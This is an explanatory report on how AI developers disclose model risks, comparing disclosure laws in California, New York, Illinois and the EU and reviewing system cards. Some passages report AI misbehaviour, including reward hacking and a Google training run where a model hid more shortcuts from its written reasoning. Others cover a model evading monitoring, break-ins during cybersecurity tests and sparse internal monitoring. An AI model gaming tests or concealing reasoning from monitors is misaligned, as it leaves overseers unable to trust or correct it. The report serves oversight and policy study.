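Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models, along with 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They searched for material between July and October 2025 and covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 meant the report contained nothing on the subject, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant concrete results with little explanation, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the results.

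Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies on these specific subjects but scored developers' general release documents, many of which omit some of the subjects. The developers' score is informative even on its own, because an average below 1 means that they typically offered less than a vague mention.

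The averages also vary between developers. In a sample of 16, Google scored highest at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18, while OpenAI scored 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Meta averaged 2.75 on environmental costs and Anthropic scored 0. Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the labour of data workers and content moderators, and outsiders rarely covered it either. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they cannot find out what its developer paid the people who labelled its data.

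Developers now report on the environment much less often. The average environmental score was 2.25 for the four models in the study released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Different developers released models in those periods, so the two averages aren't directly comparable, but Reuel and colleagues found a similar decline within individual companies. The trend for bias is less clear. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release, yet the average score for bias reporting across all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

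The researchers also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the environmental figures, since developers that once published their energy use evidently knew how to measure it.

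The study's scores measure how much detail a report contains, not how good its tests were, so a developer could score 3 with a badly designed bias test. The study also leaves out effects on jobs, trust and inequality because they depend on how people use a model. Its data stop in October 2025, so they exclude models released in 2026.

Leading reviews of AI risk do not fill all of these gaps. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright in 2025, but the 2026 edition is limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still has chapters on labour markets and human autonomy, and is meant to complement other reports that address the broader concerns.

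### A model that passes every catastrophic threshold

A hypothetical chat model has 200 million users. It gives no useful help with weapons, shows no sign of evading control, and stays below every threshold in its developer's safety framework, but it is slightly too reassuring about health. In a given year, 21 in every 1,000 users put off seeing a doctor about a serious symptom, compared with the 20 who would have done so without the model.

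Suppose a model raises each user's risk of delaying a visit to the doctor by a tenth of a percentage point. Among 200 million users, 200,000 more people would delay. A risk report on catastrophic threats could correctly omit this, but it would be a central finding of an impact assessment that considered the number of people affected as well as the harm to a typical user. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the severity of an impact depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right.

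The model may also prompt 300,000 other people to see a doctor sooner. On those numbers it does more good than harm, but it may help and harm different people. The average also doesn't show whether the delays fall mainly on people who have no regular doctor to correct the model's advice. The developer should also ask whether it could retrain the model to be less reassuring and keep most of the benefit. If it could, the model's overall benefit is a weak reason to leave the fault in place.

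Any product with 200 million users will harm someone slightly, so the list of effects could be endless. The developer therefore needs a rule for what to include, based on how many people are affected and how serious the harm is, and it should publish that rule before it knows the results.

### Developers and deployers

The case for leaving impact assessment to deployers is that effects depend on context. A hospital that uses a model knows its patients, what happens to a message marked as routine, and whether a nurse is on duty at night. The model's developer knows none of this, and may not know that the hospital is a customer. If it tried to assess every possible use, it would probably produce a long document of vague warnings. Reuel and colleagues accept much of this argument. They limited their study to effects that developers can assess without a particular use in mind, because developers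 often lack the knowledge needed for other assessments.

This argument is weaker for a developer's own products. A developer that runs a chatbot used by millions of people is also its deployer, and nobody else is better placed to assess its effects.

Deployers also depend on information from companies further up the supply chain. Under Article 27, a deployer must take account of information from the system's provider, and in similar cases it may rely on the provider's existing assessment. The provider may have built the system on another company's model. If that model's developer never tested it in Portuguese, the hospital may discover problems in that language only when they affect its patients. Relying on the provider's assessment saves the hospital work, but it also means accepting the judgement of a company that profits from the sale.

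Some effects are too small for any single deployer to detect. Suppose a chain of clinics offers the overly reassuring model to 5,000 patients. It would expect about 100 delayed visits a year without the model and 105 with it, but chance alone commonly moves that number by about 10 either way. Across 200 million users, the same effect would add 200,000 delayed visits a year, about 100 times the usual chance variation. Only someone who can combine data from many products, usually the developer, has a realistic chance of noticing the problem.

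The developer's information is incomplete, though. Its records of conversations don't show what users did afterwards, so it would need surveys or health data to count delayed visits. Contracts may also prevent it from reading business customers' traffic. If it publishes the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, it can see almost nothing about how people use those copies.

Barrett and colleagues sensibly suggest that an organisation should take on the assessments for which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the chain. On that principle, the developer should report on the model's biases, its energy and water use and the labour behind its data, and should track effects across the products it can observe. The hospital should assess what happens to its own patients and tell the developer about faults in the model. For a model with published weights,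 deployers would have to pool their findings with one another or with public researchers, because no single company can see enough of the model's use to detect small effects.

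## What the law requires developers to publish

A law can require a developer to tell the public about a model's risks, tell only a regulator, or keep internal records that officials can request. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each combine these approaches. The public usually gets the developer's general method and a summary of its results, while the supporting evidence goes to a regulator or stays inside the company.

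### Which developers the state laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later refinement. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune is covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can qualify.

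New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. A developer can work out early whether it will cross them. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a more efficiently trained model could be just as capable while staying below the thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

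- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

### California's public and confidential documents

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, secure their model weights and manage the risk from models they use internally. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

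Each time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer only has to include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

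SB 53 treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer must therefore publish a report even if it offers the model only to approved organisations, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2.

Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. Outsiders cannot obtain these summaries or incident reports under California's public records law. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

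Few events count as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model qualify only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring qualifies only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The only other qualifying event is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Breaking into real systems, as Claude did in the four incidents during cybersecurity tests, would not be enough by itself.

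A developer may keep the full assessments behind the summaries private, along with its test transcripts. For a released model, SB 53 does not require the developer to send state officials anything more detailed than the public report. Employees who work on these risks may take information to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law.

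### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same framework and release report.

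New York is stricter in a few respects. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" in the framework. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. A large developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The office that administers the Act can also consider adding publication requirements through its own rules.

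Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an annual third-party audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement as going significantly further than California or New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. A large developer must publish the audit report, with any permitted redactions, and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report.

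It is less clear when Illinois will start requiring release reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate date for them, which suggests January 2027, when most of the Act takes effect according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's reading. But in these reports, large developers must summarise assessments they made under their frameworks, which Illinois does not require until 2028. The uncertainty should matter little, because California and New York will already require almost the same report.

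### The EU Model Report and its public summary

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. This threshold is a tenth of the American one.

A developer can show that it meets these duties through the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. In the text carried by the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to "reporting to the AI Office", the European Commission body that oversees these models, through a Safety and Security Model Report that they create "before placing a model on the market". For the public, they commit only to "publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports as necessary".

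The Model Report is much more detailed than anything the state laws require at release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the developer must say why it considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. It must describe how it elicited the model's abilities, compare the scores with human baselines, and provide five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also outline its development plans for the next six months. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify that decision.

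Publication is "necessary" under the Code where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Even then, the developer can publish only high-level summaries of the results and safeguards. It need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable under the Code. Since the developer is the first to judge what is necessary, a model could reach the market without any public summary of its risks.

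The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training and to keep other technical documentation ready for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models. The Code's text on this documentation, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), encourages developers to consider publishing it but does not require them to. The documentation covers energy use, so a developer that has stopped publishing its models' energy consumption may still have to record it for the EU.

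### The duties side by side

The table shows the main documents. For New York and Illinois, the dates in the first column are when the duty begins.

| Document | Recipient | Timing | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: California; New York (January 2027); Illinois (January 2028) | Public | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | How a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
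| Transparency report: California; New York (January 2027); Illinois (probably January 2027) | Public | At or before release | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Internal-use summary: California; New York and Illinois (January 2027) | State only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use |
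| Critical incident report: California; New York and Illinois (January 2027) | State only | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | Date, short description and why the incident qualifies |
| Developer disclosure statement: New York and Illinois (January 2027) | State | Before operating there; renew every two years in New York and yearly in Illinois | Company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts |
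| Audit report: Illinois (January 2028) | Public and state, with redactions | Yearly; publish within 30 days of receiving it | Whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and its internal controls |
| EU safety framework, under the Code | AI Office | Within five business days of confirming it | Risk criteria, safeguards, triggers for tests and who is responsible |
| EU Model Report, under the Code | AI Office | By market launch, with a possible 15-day extension; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Detailed evidence, safeguards and reasons for proceeding |
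| EU summaries of the framework and Model Report, under the Code | Public, where necessary | No fixed date | High-level results and safeguards |
| EU serious incident report, under the Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | What happened, who suffered harm, the model's role and the response |
| EU training-content summary, under the Act | Public | By market launch | Summary of training content, on an official template |
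| EU technical documentation, under the Act and Code | AI Office on request; companies building on the model | Ready at market launch; normally within 14 days of such a company's request | Design, data, uses, computing power and energy, with some items only for officials |

### A model released in March 2028

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU Code and releases a model in March 2028, when all these laws are in force. Training the model took 3 × 10^26 operations. As in the earlier example, the model completed 70 of 100 break-in tasks, and the company concluded that its safeguards make serious harm unlikely.

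The American release report would give the model's intended uses and summarise the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. The company could probably write that the model stayed below its threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that one outside evaluator took part. It is unclear whether the company would have to publish the score of 70, the number of attempts at each task or how well untrained people did, and without these details readers could not check its conclusion.

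The published report might not cover the hospital attack. The state laws count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step falls outside the definition. An attack on one small hospital might also fall below the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The company could still assess such attacks under its own framework, but these definitions do not require it to.

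The Code requires signatories to consider the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the Model Report would give the AI Office the tests, the human baseline and the company's reasons for proceeding. The European public would get a high-level summary of this if publication was necessary, and otherwise only the training-content summary.

Illinois would require the company to make its American risk summaries machine-readable, which would help researchers compare developers. The auditor's report would come later, possibly months after the model's release. If a start-up with $80 million in revenue and no large affiliates released the same model, the American public would get only the basic facts, without any risk assessment or audit.

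### A model that stays inside the company

If the company then trains a more capable model and uses it for a year only to write code and run experiments, no state would require a release report, because no third party can use the model. The public could read in the framework how the company says it manages internal risk, but would not learn what the company found about this model, or even that the model existed.

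California would receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, but nobody could obtain that summary through a public records request. New York might receive nothing, because the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model built and run entirely in California.

From 2028, the Illinois auditor would have access to the material reasonably necessary to check compliance, including how the company follows its framework for internal models. The published audit report might reveal a serious lapse, but the auditor would not have to describe each model.

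The EU Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so the company would not normally have to submit one for a model used only in internal research. The AI Office might still learn of the model in other ways. For example, the company's report on an earlier model has to cover its development plans for the next six months, including its use of other AI systems. None of this information would automatically become public. The state laws would not have required Anthropic to disclose what it published about Model 2.

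### "Trust but verify"

The main argument for disclosure laws starts from the problem that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate too early, but serious harm may occur if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma".

SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management because they already have much of the expertise and evidence that governments lack. In return, they must disclose what they do and what they find. Government bodies then check those claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better rules. Disclosure has to be compulsory because, as California's legislature found, not all developers volunteer consistent and sufficient information.

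This argument is a persuasive case for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the evidence existing and on someone checking it. SB 53 doesn't specify a test, and it requires summaries of "any" assessment of internal use, so a company that investigates less may have less to send. Companies must also have a method for assessing internal risk, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

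Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. The law does not provide for officials to test models or routinely inspect the evidence behind a summary. Singer and colleagues support the law's approach but accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. These ties are a reason to want checks by people who work for neither organization, though they do not refute the group's argument.

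### Burden, scope and paperwork

Companies have some reason to call these laws burdensome. Hochul objected that New York's first version would impose "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment addressed much of her objection by following California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' rules as "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Large developers are unlikely to leave these states to avoid the rules, since lawmakers estimate that the three make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

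A company can also reuse much of its work, for example by putting the release report in its system card. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and SB 53. The remaining burden is greatest where the laws differ, especially in their deadlines for reporting incidents. All three states let a developer meet incident-reporting duties by following a designated federal standard, which would help if a suitable one existed. Most of the cost falls on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and it seems modest compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

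The objection about scope is harder to answer. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with state AI laws on bias, discrimination and consumer deception. Those laws may address some other harms, but they do not make a frontier developer's release report an impact assessment. The three frontier laws would not require the developer to report the 200,000 delayed doctor's visits in the earlier chatbot example, because the delays would not come from a single incident or fit any of the listed kinds of conduct. The EU Code is broader, because signatories must consider risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. But those risks must meet its definition of "systemic", and most of the developer's findings go to the AI Office. Legislators who want the public to know about ordinary harms will need to require separate reports on them.

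Critics also worry that disclosure creates paperwork without making models safer. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and finds only partial or vague alignment with the principles it tested. The states let developers set their own thresholds and do not require officials to approve a model before release. Signatories to the EU Code commit to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

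Publication can still change behaviour because a company that has publicly described a safeguard may have to explain why it was not working. The state laws also require large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Illinois audit strengthens this effect but does not show whether the framework is good, so an auditor could find that a company had faithfully followed a weak policy. However, an auditor checking internal controls might have noticed sooner that Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for its contractors.

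## What developers publish in practice

Under state laws, a developer can meet its duties at release by publishing a few summaries. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish far more about their leading models, but the extra detail does not always make their conclusions easier to check.

### Documents for recent flagship models

Anthropic and Google cover similar topics, so their documents are the easiest to compare. The table compares Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz outlines it, with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

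| Question | Anthropic: Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| When did it appear? | Within two days of release | In the month of release, with a safety post on the day |
| Which severe risks does it cover? | Biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; automated AI research; loss of control |
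| Did the developer test safeguards? | Yes, including defences against instructions hidden in material the model reads | Yes, in cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm |
| Did outsiders test the model? | Yes, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute | Yes, on weapons, hacking and manipulation |
| Does it state the remaining risk? | Yes, "low" for misalignment | It gives an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk and the assumptions behind it |
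| Does it cover social effects? | Influence campaigns | Harmful manipulation |

The delay between a model's release and its safety publication depends on what counts as release. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Google opened it to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post. About two hours later, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes its approach to safety. The delay is 13 days if counted from the first announcement, but the public could not use the model for most of that time. Google did worse in 2025, when it published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late.

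Google tests its safeguards separately for coverage (whether they respond to the full range of dangerous requests) and robustness (whether they hold up when someone deliberately tries to get round them). A filter could catch every plainly worded request about nerve agents and still miss one disguised as fiction. In September, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. That result is reassuring about robustness, but how reassuring depends on how long people looked and how skilled they were.

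To assess social effects, both companies test whether a model could help manipulate people. Anthropic's September card also included tests on users' wellbeing and bias. None of these tests can show effects that appear only once a model is in use.

OpenAI published a more alarming capability finding for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system in expert-led tests, and built working attacks on them. The "Critical" rating describes capability, not residual risk. OpenAI disclosed in the same card that the model had become substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which weakens a safeguard developers might otherwise rely on.

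Meta and xAI, SpaceX's AI division, have emphasised other subjects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that Meta's documents for Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint and community governance, as well as safeguards and critical risks. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses, how well it resists attack and whether it could help with dangerous science. The company's earlier *Grok 4 model card* (2025) sorted its tests into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. It also covered both the consumer product and the version that businesses build on, which is good practice because the two may have different safeguards. These documents describe 2025 models, and both companies have since released others, so the documents are a better guide to the companies' habits than to their current products.

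Chinese developers also publish such documents. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares them, includes entries for Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from August. Both companies have often published their models' weights. For a model with public weights, the most useful safeguard test measures how easily a user could train the model to stop refusing and how dangerous it would be afterwards. The developer should report those results, because a filter on DeepSeek's own website, for example, does not protect a copy on someone else's computer, and DeepSeek cannot recall that copy if it later finds a fault.

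### Why length is a poor measure

System cards have grown much longer. Workroom Productions (2026) counts six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The longer card covers far more, including the risks of deployment, but it also includes a psychologist's analysis of the model and its responses to an irritating, repetitive prompt. These may interest researchers, but they don't help a hospital decide whether the model is safe to use.

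Within a single document, the length of a section is also a poor guide to how rigorously the developer tested for a risk or how serious that risk is. Google takes about 11 pages to assess whether Argon has reached the critical capability level for manipulation, and about two to do the same for cybersecurity.

A model card's usefulness depends less on its length than on how many of the developer's main conclusions a reader could check. For each conclusion, the reader should be able to find the evidence and say what result would have changed the developer's mind. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) argues that developers now answer publicly for their models through these documents, even when the evidence most critical to the decision stays out of public view.

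The biology results for Mythos 5.2 are detailed but hard to interpret. In one exercise, participants in two groups used the model for up to 16 hours to work on a scientific problem, one group on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one group 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within the time allowed without the model. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

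Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold, which concerns a model's ability to replace rare experts. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher score would have led to the opposite conclusion. Even with all the scores, readers cannot tell whether a 4 out of 10 would have crossed the threshold.

For automated research, by contrast, Anthropic has a numerical threshold that critics can check its decisions against, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Shortly before Mowshowitz reviewed the card, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects strongly. METR's central estimate is just below 2, so it doesn't settle the matter, but outsiders can see what the disagreement is about.

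### Systematic comparisons

Reading a few cards closely shows how good those cards are, but not whether they are typical. Several groups have therefore compared many developers' documents against the same list.

For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the EU Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Most of the measures therefore had some precedent in the industry, although no single company had necessarily adopted them all. The researchers did not treat a relevant passage as proof of compliance.

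In the AI Transparency Atlas, published in December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. This variation makes it hard to find the same fact in two cards. More than 90 of the 100 cards described the model's architecture and its test results. About 65 mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

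The researchers then devised a 100-point scale and used software to apply it to 50 models. For each item, the software searched the web for public documents, and three language models separately graded the information as detailed, only mentioned or absent. The majority grade counted. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

Leading companies, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. The largest gap concerned deception by the model, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 out of 200 on false statements and 116 on child safety.

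These scores measure only how much a developer discloses on the subjects the researchers chose. The scale gives 1 point for the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and 2 for the model's token count. It has no item for residual risk, so a developer could score highly without saying how dangerous its model is. The software may also have graded some items as absent because its search missed them. Mamirov and colleagues describe 23 subsections, but their scoring table lists 36.

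A developer's score depends heavily on the list of items assessed. Anthropic, for example, is among the leaders in the Atlas but scored poorly in Reuel and colleagues' study of social impacts. The two findings are compatible because the Atlas assigns many points to severe risks, which Anthropic writes about at length, and only one to environmental impacts. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses a third list.

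The 2026 Free Systems comparison is meant for a wider audience. It turns 28 model cards from nine developers into trading cards so that people can compare models, assess the safety evidence and look for gaps. Nine of the model cards are from OpenAI and seven are from Anthropic, so readers can follow those companies' reporting from one model to the next. xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek have only one each, too few to show whether their reporting is getting better or worse. The newest entries date from September 2026, before Argon and the Claude 5.2 models.

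The entry for GPT-6 Astra condenses a document of about 28,000 words and opens with a capability rating of 99 and scores on reasoning and mathematics tests. A drawback of this format is that someone who reads only the top of the card learns how capable the model is but nothing about its safety.

### What Google learned from a training mistake

Google's report on Argon includes a disclosure about reward hacking that is useful well beyond Google. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair.

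Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them in its reasoning.

Google found that the model hacked more but wrote about it less, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61 per cent during training, while features of the model's answers associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

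If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26 per cent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, the totals would change as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of hidden shortcuts quadruples. The number the model mentions falls by only about 10 per cent, compared with the 61 per cent fall in hacking-related words, perhaps because the model writes less about each shortcut. A developer that tracked only those words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

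In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change, rather than the model simply writing less about hacking as training went on. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. Outsiders still have reason to ask every developer whether any part of training rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. If it did, reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence that the model behaved well. This matters for arguments like the one in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which relies partly on models being poor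 at leaving things out of their written reasoning.

Cheng also points out that a release document can't include results from tests that don't yet exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability had not been created. Developers should therefore add important new results to a model's card for as long as people use the model.

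### Whether candour is punished

A developer that searches harder for problems will usually find more of them, and may look worse as a result. Suppose one company's model has 10 serious faults, and the company finds and publishes 8. A rival's model has 20, but the rival searches less carefully and publishes the 4 it finds. A reader who counts published faults will think the first model is twice as bad, even though it has half as many faults.

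There is good evidence that candour brings bad publicity, and a developer that publishes nothing is harder to criticise. InfoQ's headline about the "Critical" rating came from OpenAI's own card, and the story about Anthropic's missing bioweapons filters came from Anthropic's risk report. Congressman Casar pressed Anthropic for records of cybersecurity incidents after it had disclosed several.

But these cases do not show that the companies lost customers, staff or investment. Nor do they clearly show that people punished the companies for being candid. Someone who objects to Anthropic switching off a bioweapons filter is objecting to what the company did, and would have had at least as much reason to object if a journalist had uncovered it. To measure how much candour itself harms a company, researchers would need to compare a company that disclosed a problem with one that had the same problem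 and kept quiet, but companies that keep quiet are hard to find.

Developers' omissions are indirect evidence that they fear disclosure would hurt them. One example is the lack of environmental reporting that a developer described to Reuel and colleagues. But this omission could also be due to low demand, since a company gains little by continuing to publish its energy use if no customer asks about it.

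Specialists do sometimes respond to candour by using what they learn. Cheng quoted Google's result as data, without treating it as a scandal. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic at length but thinks most of its decisions about thresholds are good. Google's disclosure carried fairly little risk for the company, however, since it concerned a small experiment and supported an existing policy. OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Anthropic's account of its missing filters are better tests of whether companies avoid disclosures that could hurt them, because each drew attention to a danger in the company's own products or practices. Both companies published anyway, so the harm they expected was not enough to stop them.

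People who compare developers can reduce the penalty for disclosing faults by grading what a company discloses separately from how safe its model appears. The Atlas grades disclosure, and gives a detailed account of a bad result as many points as a detailed account of a good one. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies may then write their reports to raise their scores. Readers can also ask how thoroughly each developer searched for faults, and give less weight to a short list from a company that doesn't say.

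A stronger remedy would be for legislators to require every developer to run the same searches and publish the results in the same form. A company could then no longer look safer than its rivals by investigating less. SB 53 instead lets developers choose which tests to run.

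## What may be withheld, and who checks the full report

Even a developer that runs every relevant test will omit some findings from its public report. For example, a full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But the developer chooses what to remove, and readers can't tell whether it left out dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result.

### Reasons for redaction

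Keeping dangerous details from attackers protects the public most directly. It justifies removing the questions and answers from a test of weapons knowledge, but it rarely justifies removing the score, the number of participants or the company's conclusion.

Details of a company's own security deserve similar protection, because they could help someone steal a model and run it without safeguards. This reason is easier to abuse, since a company can also use it to hide weak security. Disclosure is sometimes worth a small risk. Anthropic reported that it monitors only 0.2 per cent of some internal traffic, although a model trained on the report could learn how rare the monitoring is. Outsiders could not have identified this weakness without the figure. In other cases, a company can wait to describe a flaw until it has fixed it.

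Withholding trade secrets mainly protects the firm. The public also gets some benefit, since companies invest less in research that rivals can copy, but a trade secret may be central to a safety argument. For example, if a developer penalised its model for what the model wrote in its reasoning, readers need to know, even if the training method is confidential. The developer can usually disclose that much without giving competitors the method. Where it can't, someone outside the company should see the full passage.

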